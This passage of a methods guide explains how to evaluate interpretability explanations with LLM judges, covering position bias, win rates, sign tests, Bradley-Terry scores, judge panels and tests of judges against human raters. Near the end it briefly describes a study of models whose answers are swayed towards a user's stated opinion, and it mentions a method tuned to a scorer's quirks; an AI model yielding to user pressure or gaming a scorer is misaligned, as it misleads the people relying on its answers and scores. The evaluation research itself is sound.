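All five judges favoured TELL, and the interval is far from 50%. The panel included TELL's own base model and another OpenAI model, but the average is still 69.7% without them.

A bigger problem is that only the human comments were rewritten, so any errors this introduced could count only against the humans. The example that Creo and Ranganath print contains two. One expert had noted that the text did not call the professors doctors. The rewrite changed "professors" to "instructors", and the judge ranked that comment last, partly because it made unsupported claims about instructors and doctors. Another expert had said that an AI would have written "researchers disagree on" where this text had "researchers don't agree on". The rewrite turned this into a claim that the text avoids "researchers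 don't agree on", the opposite of what the expert meant. One example can't show how common such errors were, but rewriting TELL's explanations too would have exposed both sides to them.

Length also remained unequal, with TELL's explanations averaging 444 characters and the human comments 357. In the printed example, the judge's top two choices were the two longest texts. They were also the most detailed, so the verdict may have been fair, but the design cannot show whether the judge favored detail or length.

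The five criteria fed into one ranking, so a reader can't tell whether TELL won on evidence or on plausibility. The prompt also required a unique rank for every text, even if two were equally convincing. Random order should have kept the position of the texts from consistently favoring TELL. However, Creo and Ranganath describe no repeat in a different order and no control pairs. They acknowledge that human judges would have been ideal and say they lacked the budget.

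The result shows only that several LLM judges found TELL's explanations more convincing than altered versions of the experts' comments. TELL had also been trained with a reward for credible, specific explanations, while the experts had not written for such a judge.

### A blind study of visual features

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used both people and models as judges. They explained features of DINOv3, a vision model, with generated images that activate each feature. Their method, EnergyDPS, steers an image generator towards the feature while keeping the images natural. They compared it with MACO, which adjusts an image's pixels directly, and DiffExplainer, which adjusts the text prompt of an image generator. They tuned all three to reach similar activation levels, so that no method would have an advantage just from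 activating the feature more.

EnergyDPS scored best on two automatic measures of image quality across 100 random high-activation features. On QualiCLIP it scored 0.579, compared with 0.423 for MACO and 0.326 for DiffExplainer. On NRQM it scored 6.78, barely above DiffExplainer's 6.75, while MACO scored 4.49.

Four people and two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash-Lite, then rated the images for the same 100 features. They saw four images at a time in a grid, with the method and feature number hidden. For each grid, they described the shared concept and rated its clarity from 1 to 4.

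| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Human 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Human 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Human 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

Every rater put EnergyDPS first, which is good evidence for the automatic result. The raters' descriptions were also most alike for EnergyDPS. But the size of its advantage is uncertain, because Human 1 gave it only 0.13 points more than MACO while Human 3 gave it 2.55 more, and Zhou and colleagues report no confidence intervals or statistical tests.

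Second place depends on whether the human scores are averaged over three people or all four. The paper's summary lists averages of 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which match the scores of the first three people only. Over all four, MACO averages 2.02 and DiffExplainer 1.79, which puts MACO second. EnergyDPS ranks first either way, with 2.92 in the summary and 2.88 over all four.

The raters saw only generated images, so they could judge whether four pictures had something in common but not whether the feature responds to it. Real images on which the feature was active, along with some near misses, would have let them check this. A high rating also required both a clear concept and informative images, and a method that produces natural-looking pictures has an advantage on the second.

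The blinding was probably imperfect too. MACO's images often have visible artefacts, so a rater could learn to recognise them without knowing the method's name. The prompt for the AI raters also described the four images as "related", which encourages a model to find a connection. Including a few grids that each mixed images from four different features would have shown how often the raters reported a clear concept where none existed.

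### Other blind checks of automatic scores

Several other studies used blind raters to check the scoring, without comparing two methods. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, the automatic ratings of 180 responses correlated at 0.927 with the final human ratings, about the same as the 0.930 correlation between the two human raters. *RouterInterp* (2026) explains which text a model sends to its different expert subnetworks. Human raters repeated the scorer's yes-or-no task blind on 150 examples and agreed with the scorer about as often as they agreed with each other.

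*From Input to Output* (2026) is closer to the invented team's situation because its second judge came from another developer. GPT-5.6 Sol rescored explanations of 250 features without seeing the scores or reasons from the first judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The judges agreed on whether an explanation passed in 87.1% of cases when the score was based on the feature's effect on output, and in 80.4% when it was based on the feature's function. The function score therefore depends more on the choice of judge. The check couldn't detect faults in the evidence or rules because both judges used the same ones.

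Blind judging can also narrow a claim without reversing it. One of the more efficient designs in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* performed comparably to the standard autoencoder. But at the most compressed setting, with 73 times fewer learned values, the judges' coherence ratings fell by about 0.8 points on the five-point scale, though the judges could still name a concept for 84% of those features. They saw only the passages that activated each feature most strongly, so the true loss may be larger if the compressed features are less consistent when weakly active.

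## Analysing the verdicts

The hypothetical team now has 400 verdicts on its main question, two for each of the 200 features. The Claude judge chose the new explanation in both orders for 90 features and the old one in both orders for 60. For the other 50, its choice changed with the order. In this example the judge never used the tie option, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

### The win rate and the sign test

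The team counts a feature as a win only if the judge picks the same explanation in both orders, and it counts the other 50 features as ties. With $W$ wins for the new method and $T$ ties among $n$ features, the win rate is

$$w = \frac{W + T/2}{n} = \frac{90 + 25}{200} = 0.575 .$$

Another random draw of 200 features would give a slightly different figure. The 95% interval allows for this, and its width depends on the standard deviation $s$ of the feature scores, which are 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss:

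$$s = \sqrt{\frac{W + T/4}{n} - w^2} \approx 0.426, \qquad w \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.575 \pm 0.059 .$$

The interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.63. The judge probably does prefer the new explanations overall, but the preference could be very slight.

The sign test leaves out ties. If the judge had no overall preference, each of the 150 remaining features would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 90 to 60 would then happen about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02).

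The team should report the number of ties alongside both results. The new method won 60% of the decisive features, but 9 wins, 6 losses and 185 ties would also give 60%, and that would be much less impressive. Judges also differ in how readily they call a tie. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) compares two ways for an AI companion to use its memory of a user, with two blind judges and 400 pairs. GPT-6 Pro preferred the new way in 36.5% of pairs and the old way in 21.3%, and couldn't distinguish the rest. Fable 5.1 preferred the new way in 50.8% and the old way in 28.0%. Counting each tie as half a win, the new way's win rates are about 58% and 61%. Without ties they are 63% and 64%, so the judges differed mainly in how often they picked a winner.

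A judge may choose the new explanation in one order and answer "tie" in the other. *Who Judges Matters* averages the two verdicts, which gives the new explanation a score of 0.75. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) counts this as a tie. Either rule is reasonable if the plan specifies it.

### Why 400 verdicts are not 400 observations

Putting all 400 verdicts into one test would overstate the evidence, because the verdicts aren't independent. The new method got 230 of them, two for each of its 90 wins and one for each of the 50 ties, and the old method got 170. If the verdicts were independent coin tosses, a split that uneven would have a p of about 0.003, much lower than 0.02.

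The two verdicts on a feature concern the same explanations and the same passages, so the second is partly a repeat of the first. If the team ran every prompt ten times in each order, it would collect 4,000 verdicts and the p-value would fall close to zero, but the team would learn nothing about any additional features.

A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that $k$ related ones are worth:

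$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r},$$

where $r$ is the average correlation between them. In the team's data, the correlation between the two verdicts on a feature is about 0.49. Each pair of verdicts is therefore worth $2/1.49 \approx 1.34$ independent ones, and all 400 are worth about 269. The interval above already accounts for this because it uses one score per feature.

Resampling gives the same protection without a formula, and it still works when the analysis gets more complicated:

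1. Draw 200 features at random from the 200, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep everything that belongs to a feature together, including both verdicts.
3. Calculate the win rate for this new set.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Sometimes the features themselves are related. Suppose a team compares explanations from natural language autoencoders for 200 activations, five from each of 40 documents. If one document is about a court case and the judge favours the new method's writing about law, all five verdicts will tend to go the same way. With a correlation of 0.2 within documents, the 200 comparisons give about as much information as 111 independent ones, and the interval around 0.575 widens to 0.496–0.654. That includes 0.5, so the evidence for a preference is no longer convincing. This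 team should draw whole documents in step 1. Even that is unreliable with only a handful of documents, because a few documents can't show how much documents vary.

*Who Judges Matters* resamples by prompt for the same reason, since each prompt appears in 48 of its trials. Creo and Ranganath averaged each document's 25 comparisons between TELL and the human experts into a single win rate, then ran a sign-flip test on these scores. If TELL had no advantage, a document on which it scored 0.7 would have been just as likely to score 0.3. The test therefore randomly flips the documents' scores around 0.5 many times and counts how often the flipped average is at least as high as the real one. With 200 documents, p was below 0.0001, so the result did not depend on treating the 5,000 comparisons as independent.

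### When the order decides the verdict

The 50 ties arose because the judge reversed its choice. A reversal can come from position bias, or from noise if the explanations are nearly equal and the judge's choice varies at random.

*Who Judges Matters* gives a way to tell these apart when reversals are very common. Suppose only content matters, and that in each order the judge independently picks its preferred explanation with probability $p$. It reverses if it picks the preferred one first and the other one second, or the other way round, so the probability of a reversal is

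$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{2} .$$

The reversal rate for a single pair is highest at $p = 0.5$, where the judge is guessing and the rate is one half. Mixing easy and hard pairs can't push the overall rate above one half, because no single pair can exceed it. Across the study's four judges, however, 55.4% of pairs reversed. The rates were 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen. Noise about content can't produce the overall rate or the rates for Gemma and Yi, so position must have affected the verdicts.

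If a judge ignores content and picks whatever comes first with probability $q$, it names different winners whenever it picks the same position twice:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 .$$

This is never below one half. Gemma's 78.8% corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.88, and Yi's rate to about 0.63. For Llama and Qwen, the reversal rate alone can't distinguish noise from a milder position bias.

The direction of the reversals can reveal position bias even when the rate is low. If reversals come only from noise, the judge is equally likely to pick the first explanation both times or the second both times. Suppose Claude picked the first both times for 45 of the 50 features and the second for 5. Noise would almost never produce such a split. The new explanation won 135 of 200 comparisons (67.5%) when it came first, but only 95 (47.5%) when it came second. If the team had used a single order, it could have reported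 a clear win or a slight loss, depending on which explanation came first.

The same reasoning works on published figures. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), the judge Phi-4 preferred the text shown first 58.1% of the time and gave the same verdict in both orders in 77.3% of matches. These figures imply that Phi-4 picked whichever text was shown first in both orders in about 19% of matches, and whichever was shown second in about 3%. Most of its reversals therefore came from position, even though a first-place preference of 58.1% looks mild.

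Repeating some prompts in the same order also helps, because position can't cause verdicts to change between those repeats. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged 80 prompts ten times per order. The average flip rate was 6–8% for one judge and about 3% for the other. Reversals on 25% of features would be well above that noise.

Current judges are usually more consistent than those in *Who Judges Matters* when the order of the options is swapped. Han and Kim had five models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. Consistency ranged from 78.5% of pairs (GPT-6 Luna) to 89.4% (Claude Opus 5.5). Comparing two short explanations of one feature may be harder than comparing chatbot answers, so the team should measure consistency on its own task.

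Averaging over the two orders keeps position from favouring either method. A judge that always picks the first explanation, for example, produces a tie on every feature and a win rate of exactly 0.5. But on some of the 50 tied features, the judge may have had a weak preference that position overrode. Averaging discards any such preferences, so the win rate tends to be closer to 0.5 than it would be with a judge without position bias.

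Dropping the reversed pairs can skew the result. When *Who Judges Matters* kept only the pairs with consistent verdicts, its measure of family preference rose from 0.067 to 0.211. But Qwen contributed many more of those pairs than Gemma did, so the researchers don't treat the higher figure as a correction. The invented team can still report 60% for its decisive features, as long as it says that the figure covers only features on which the judge was consistent. If most pairs reverse, using a more consistent judge is better than any adjustment to the analysis.

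### How many features to compare

The team should settle the sample size before it runs the judge. A common target is 80% power, an 80% chance of getting p below 0.05 if the preference is real. If the true share of decisive features won by the new method is $p$, the number of decisive features required is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2 .$$

For $p = 0.6$ this gives 194. The last column allows for a quarter of all features ending in ties.

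| True share won by the new method | Decisive features needed | Total features with 25% ties |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,044 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 65% | 85 | 114 |
| 70% | 47 | 63 |

Halving the difference from 50% roughly quadruples the number of features needed to detect it, so a team with 200 features can't expect to confirm a small improvement. With 150 decisive features, the invented team had only about a 69% chance of detecting a true share of 60%.

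A small sample also exaggerates the effects it does detect. With 150 decisive features, the split has to reach 88 to 62, or 58.7%, before p falls below 0.05. If the true share were 55%, every significant result in favour of the new method would overstate it.

The number of features needed depends on how often the judge prefers the new explanation, which isn't the same as how often that explanation is better. If the new explanation is better for 65% of features and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the judge will prefer the new explanation for only $0.65 \times 0.7 + 0.35 \times 0.3 = 56\%$ of features, and the number needed rises from 85 to about 540. A team that has measured its judge's error rates can correct for them, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does.

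Collecting more verdicts can't help if the judge tends to favour the wrong side. Han and Kim had a human vote for each of their 4,000 pairs of answers, which came from nine chatbots. In 23 pairings of chatbots, one chatbot had a human win rate of at least 60%. They drew random samples of each judge's verdicts to find how many it needed to favour the same chatbot as the human votes at least 95% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts for 22 of the 23 pairings. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna failed to reach 95% on 6, 8 and 16 pairings respectively, even with up to 100 verdicts. On those pairings, the judge either had no clear preference or favoured the chatbot that lost the human vote.

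### Comparing three or more methods

Suppose the team adds a third method, which revises the new method's explanations, and has Claude compare every pair of methods on the same 200 features. The Bradley–Terry model turns these results into one score per method. If the scores are $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$, the probability that method $i$ beats method $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}} .$$

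Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. The team therefore sets the old method's score to 0. The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the observed results most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. The best fit gives the new method a score of 0.27 and the revised method 0.65.

| Comparison | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
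|---|---|---|
| New against old | 0.575 | 0.568 |
| Revised against old | 0.650 | 0.657 |
| Revised against new | 0.600 | 0.593 |

The fitted rates are within 0.01 of the observed ones, so a single scale describes these results well. When every pair of methods is compared equally often, as here, ranking by average win rate gives the same order. The model is more useful when some pairs are compared more often than others or never compared, though a chain of comparisons still has to connect all the methods. A method that wins every comparison would get an infinite score, and Han and Kim prevent this by adding half a win in each direction for every pair.

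The model assumes that each method has the same strength against every opponent. If method A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, the model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Such a cycle could arise if the judge rewards detail in one comparison and brevity in another. A single score also hides differences between features, for instance if the revised method is much better on rare features and slightly worse on common ones. The team should therefore always publish the table of observed win rates alongside the scores.

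Another assumption is that verdicts are independent once the scores are known. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) states it explicitly for a related model. The assumption fails for the invented team because each feature appears in all three comparisons, so an unusually poor old explanation loses twice. The scores can still be sensible, but the software's standard errors will be wrong. Resampling whole features and refitting the model each time gives better intervals.

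Arnaudo and colleagues also include a term $\beta$ for position. With $\sigma$ for the logistic function and $\Delta$ for the difference in scores, the item shown first wins with probability $\sigma(\Delta + \beta)$. The new method beat the old one 67.5% of the time when shown first and 47.5% when shown second, which gives $\Delta \approx 0.32$ and $\beta \approx 0.42$. Without the position effect, the predicted win rate is $\sigma(0.32) \approx 0.58$, almost the same as the plain average of 0.575. The term makes little difference here because every pair appeared in both orders, but it would matter if one method had come first more often.

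Rankings built this way can be accurate. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt compared Bradley–Terry rankings from LLM judges with rankings by accuracy on five benchmarks whose questions have known answers. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.79. But in about 60% of pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, and the judges then relied on superficial cues such as repetitive text. A team comparing two good methods will have many such pairs, in which both explanations fit the passages.

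When there was no answer key, the choice of judge mattered more. Depending on the judge, Han and Kim's rankings of the nine chatbots correlated with the ranking from human votes at a tau of 0.17 to 0.89. A Bradley–Terry model summarises a judge's preferences without improving them.

### Combining several judges

Claude's win rate of 0.575 is only slightly above 0.5, so the invented team adds the Gemini and Mistral judges named in its plan. Each judges the same 200 features in both orders. The last column gives p-values adjusted for running three tests.

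| Judge | New wins | Old wins | Ties | Win rate | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 90 | 60 | 50 | 0.575 | 0.018 | 0.054 |
| Gemini | 86 | 64 | 50 | 0.555 | 0.086 | 0.17 |
| Mistral | 78 | 72 | 50 | 0.515 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Showing every row prevents a misleading summary such as "one of three judges found a significant difference". Claude's and Gemini's results differ by only four features, so they hardly conflict, even though just one of their p-values is below 0.05.

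The adjustment is needed because running more tests gives more chances of a false alarm. With three independent tests and no real differences, the chance that at least one gives p below 0.05 is $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. Creo and Ranganath applied it to the results from their five judges, and all five still clearly preferred TELL. The correction can also change a conclusion. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tests ways of reducing judges' biases, judging in both orders improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts with an uncorrected p of 0.004, but the improvement was no longer significant after Holm's correction for 20 tests.

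If the plan had made Claude's verdict the only main test, its p-value of 0.018 would need no adjustment, and the other judges' verdicts would show how much the result depends on Claude. If a win with any of the three judges would have counted as success, the team has to use the adjusted p-value of 0.054.

A single test of the whole panel avoids the problem. The team averages the three judges' scores for each feature, giving 200 averages with a mean of 0.548. If the judges' scores correlate at 0.6, the 95% interval is about 0.497 to 0.599. If the team treated all 600 scores as independent, it would get an interval of 0.514 to 0.583 and wrongly conclude that the panel had a clear preference.

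Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, show how often this mistake changes a result. They used ten judges (five open models with two prompts each) and repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs of responses. In one set, pooling all 1,000 votes gave a z-score of 2.03, just past the usual threshold of 1.96, while treating each pair as one observation gave 1.52. The pooled test alone was significant in 28% of the sets on one type of task, and in at most 2% on two other types.

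The formula for $k_{\text{eff}}$ also shows how much a panel adds. Here $r$ is the correlation between the judges' errors, which the team has to estimate from pairs with known answers. Three judges with an error correlation of 0.6 count as

$$\frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.6} \approx 1.4$$

independent judges. That is a realistic figure for leading models from different developers. Hossain and colleagues measured correlations of 0.56 and 0.60 on two datasets for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

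Adding more judges soon stops helping, since $k_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/r$. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the questions in one dataset, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other datasets the best member beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Without an answer key, though, a team wouldn't know which member was best, so a panel can still protect it from picking a poor one.

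The gain in independence from mixing model families varies. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks product labels with 21 combinations of judge and prompt, the error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. The 21 combinations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues expected a similar gain but found it on only one of two datasets. Mixing strong and weak judges reduced the overlap in errors more reliably. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 on one dataset, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The effective number measures how independent the errors are, so it shouldn't be the only basis for choosing a panel.

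### Reading the result

In the main example, the automatic score rose and Claude preferred the new explanations, which makes it less likely that the gain came only from wording that suits the scorer. But a judge can be consistently wrong and still produce a small p-value. Han and Kim's study had 23 pairings with a statistically clear human result. Among these, GPT-6 Luna reached a significant conclusion for 14 and matched the human direction for only 7. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may be why it did so badly.

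In the same study, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite each matched the human result on 22 of the 23 pairings and made the same mistake on the other one, so requiring these two developers' judges to agree improved nothing. Requiring Luna to agree with either of them removed most of Luna's errors but left 15 pairings without a conclusion. Of the 8 remaining conclusions, 7 were right. For the invented team, Claude's agreement is therefore most informative if there was a real chance that the scorer had been misled. That agreement doesn't confirm the size of the gain, because a win rate of 0.575 and a rise of 0.10 in balanced accuracy are on different scales.

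**The judge prefers the old method.** If the counts were reversed, with 60 wins for the new method and 90 for the old, the new method's win rate would be 0.425, with an interval of about 0.37 to 0.48. One possible explanation is that the team tuned its method to quirks of the scorer. Another is that the judge favours some feature of the old explanations, such as their brevity. The score and the judge may also accurately measure different qualities.

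*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) reports a case of this last kind. It compares ordinary sparse autoencoders, which work on one token at a time, with new ones trained on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation. In a matching test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read descriptions of the features active in a turn and tried to pick that turn out of ten. It was right 95.0% of the time with one version of the ordinary features and 73.9% with the new ones. When asked which list described a turn more completely, the same model chose the new features over that ordinary version in 79.7% of comparisons.

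Der and colleagues explain that a distinctive detail is the easiest way to identify a text, while broad features cover more of what it is about. A measure of text similarity that used no judge also favoured the new features for coverage. However, the judge compared the lists with a summary by Claude, and that summary may have left out the details that the ordinary features capture. The invented team's score and its question to the judge are both supposed to measure how well an explanation matches a feature's activity, so a reversal would be harder to dismiss. The team should first check whether the two do concern the same quality.

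Another judge can show whether the reversal is specific to Claude. In *ProactBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 ranked first when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but Qwen3.5-397B ranked first when the judge was either Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.6. Agreement between two outside judges is better evidence against the original result than one judge's verdict, although this comparison used only 50 conversations. Whatever the additional judge prefers, the team has to report the first judge's verdicts too.

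**The judge finds no difference.** Suppose the new explanation wins on 80 features and the old one on 70, with 50 ties. The win rate is 0.525 and the sign test gives a p of about 0.46. Reporting that the judge refuted the improvement would be wrong, because the 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.59. That range includes no difference, a slight advantage for the old method, and the 0.575 that looked like support in the main example.

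The number of reversals helps to explain a result near 0.5. If Gemma's rate from *Who Judges Matters* applied here, about 158 of the 200 features would end in ties. The remaining 42 would be too few to detect anything but a large difference between the methods, and the team would have learned more about the judge than about the explanations. If the judge reverses few verdicts and picks the right answer on the control pairs, a result near 0.5 is better evidence that the methods are close.

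To claim that the methods are equally good, the team has to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that range. If the team counts any win rate between 0.45 and 0.55 as equal, and a quarter of features end in ties, it needs about 790 features to have an 80% chance of showing that the methods are equal when they really are. With 200 features, it would be accurate to report that the judge showed no clear preference and that the test could have missed a modest one.

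## Testing the judge

The invented team's Claude judge chose the new explanation for 60% of the 150 decisive features. That figure means little until the team knows how often Claude picks the better explanation. To find out, the team can compare Claude's verdicts with people's, or test Claude on pairs where the better explanation is already known. Once the team has measured Claude's error rates, it can work out what the 60% implies about the explanations.

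### Agreement with people

Suppose three researchers read the same passages as Claude for 100 features. They answer the same question (new, old or tie) without knowing which method produced which explanation or what Claude chose. The team could count how often Claude agrees with them, but some agreement will be due to chance. If two people each answer "new" for 90% of pairs and "old" for the rest, they will agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of pairs even if they assign those answers at random.

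Cohen's kappa removes this lucky agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} .$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. If the two people above agreed on 85% of pairs, their kappa would be only 0.17.

The two people who checked answers for *Who Judges Matters* agreed on 66.5% of 400 pairs, with a kappa of 0.482. These figures imply that chance would have produced about 35% agreement, so their agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. A third person labelled the pairs, but the researchers excluded those labels under criteria set in advance.

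The study's panel of judges gave the same verdict as the two people on 57.1% of the 266 pairs where the people agreed. Always giving the most common human answer would have matched 42.1%. The panel still disagreed with both people on about 114 pairs that were clear enough for them to agree on, though position bias may account for some of these disagreements. The researchers do not present the human labels as validation of the judges. If the invented team got a result like this for Claude, it would have little reason to trust a win rate of 60%.

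Agreement also depends on what the raters have to assess. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o and a Mistral model with people on explanations of a program that tells two species of iris apart. Each rater used an explanation to predict the species, then rated five statements, including one about whether they trusted the explanation to guide their decision. The researchers concluded that the models could assess explanations with such ratings but were not ready to replace human judges. A model's rating of its own trust is also hard to interpret. Answers to the invented team's question about how well an explanation fits twelve passages are easier to compare across people and models.

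### The alternative annotator test

Kappa doesn't say how much agreement is enough. If people agree with each other on two thirds of pairs, a judge that agrees with them equally often may be as good as one more person. The alternative annotator test, from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, makes this comparison directly. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

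1. Leave out one person. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who gave the same answer as the judge, and the share who gave the same answer as the person left out.
2. Give the judge a point if its share is at least as high as the person's, and give the person a point if theirs is at least as high as the judge's. If the shares are equal, both get a point.
3. Average the points over all items. Call the judge's average $\rho^f$ and the person's $\rho^h$.
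4. Test whether $\rho^f$ is greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance chosen in advance.
5. Repeat this for each person, and correct for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which allows for tests that share data.
6. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of people against whom the judge passed. The judge passes overall if this is at least 0.5.

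The winning rate describes the judge and is unrelated to the win rate of a method's explanations.

The tolerance reflects the fact that people cost more than a model, so a team might accept a slightly worse judge. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. Its effect can be large. Suppose Claude and the first researcher match the others equally well on 80 of the 100 features, Claude does better on 9 and the researcher does better on 11. Then $\rho^f = 0.89$ and $\rho^h = 0.91$. With $d$ for the researcher's point minus Claude's on each item, and $s$ for the standard deviation of $d$, the test statistic is

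$$t = \frac{\bar{d} - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.02 - 0.15}{0.449/\sqrt{100}} \approx -2.9 ,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.002. Claude passes against this researcher despite doing slightly worse. With no tolerance, $t$ would be about 0.4 and Claude would fail. A pass therefore means that the judge is not much worse than a person, and the tolerance defines "much".

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) used the test on a judge of feature explanations. To check whether an explanation captures a feature's effect on the target model's output, they amplified the feature while the model wrote text, then did the same with two random features. GPT-4o mini picked which of the three sets of text matched the explanation.

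To justify using this judge, the researchers had three graduate students do the same task for 100 features, half from Llama 3.1 8B and half from Gemma 2 2B. With a tolerance of 0.15, the judge passed against all three students, for a winning rate of 1. The researchers report a single p-value of 0.03 for the three tests.

This result supports using GPT-4o mini in place of another graduate student to match an explanation to one of three sets of text. It doesn't show that the model can choose between two explanations of the same feature. All 100 explanations also came from one method, which builds them from the words a feature promotes in the output, but the judge then scored explanations from several other methods. If the judge matched one method's explanations better than another's, the test would not have revealed that, and the comparison between methods could be biased.

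Gur-Arieh and colleagues also checked the comparison with human raters. Six graduate students rated explanations from three of the methods for 100 features, and the overall pattern agreed with the automatic evaluations. But the method based on promoted words did slightly worse than expected at describing a feature's effect on output. The researchers suggest that people find it hard to spot subtle changes across many texts. This is plausible, since the researchers report that the judge outperformed the students on the matching task. The judge might also have been too generous to that method, and the human ratings are not enough to determine which reason is correct.

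### When judges fail the test

A judge for pairwise comparisons may fail the test. In MT-Bench, one of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues used, experts compared pairs of chatbot conversations. They agreed 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49, much like the people in *Who Judges Matters*. All six models had a winning rate of zero on this dataset, even with a tolerance of 0.2.

GPT-4o failed the test on MT-Bench, although it was at least as good as the left-out expert on 77% of the items. Items on which the two did equally well count for both, so the expert's figure could be even higher. The failure is not conclusive, because an average of only two experts labelled each item, and leaving one out often left a single expert to compare against. The models also date from 2024.

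A judge can pass the test on one question and fail it on another about the same text. In a dataset of summaries, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and consistency. Consistency measures whether a summary agrees with its source, so it is the closest of the four to checking an explanation against passages. The invented team should run the test on its accuracy question, because a pass on clarity may not carry over.

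Newer models still fail often. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for datasets in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, then replaces one label per item with the judge's. It compares agreement before and after the replacement using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two raters. The judge passes if the replacement is unlikely to raise disagreement by more than 10%.

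Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. Of the 201 combinations of judge and dataset, 71 passed with the default prompt. That number rose to 95 when each judge could use the best of up to five prompting techniques, though some of the increase is probably luck, because the study used the same items to pick the technique and to test it. Results varied greatly by dataset. For example, every judge passed the test with restaurant reviews, and none passed with persuasion.

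One dataset of small images had correct labels, so the researchers could check whether the right judges passed the test. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. In simulations with 100 items, judges that were better than the people passed 88% of the time, and worse judges passed less than 5%.

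But when people hardly agree, a bad judge can pass because replacing a person with it makes little difference. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The invented team should therefore calculate agreement among its three researchers first. If it is very low, the explanations may be too similar to separate or the question may be unclear, and a pass would not help validate the judge. No test of this kind can detect a bias that the people and the judge share.

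### Planting an answer

Human labels are expensive and can be wrong. A cheaper check is to deliberately put a difference into the explanations and see whether the judge finds it. This is especially useful when a judge reports no difference.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, Sood ran such a check on explanations from two natural language autoencoders, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. He asked each model questions with and without pressure, such as a user stating an opinion. He called a case swayed if the pressure moved the model's answer towards the suggested option, and tested whether the explanations revealed which cases were swayed.

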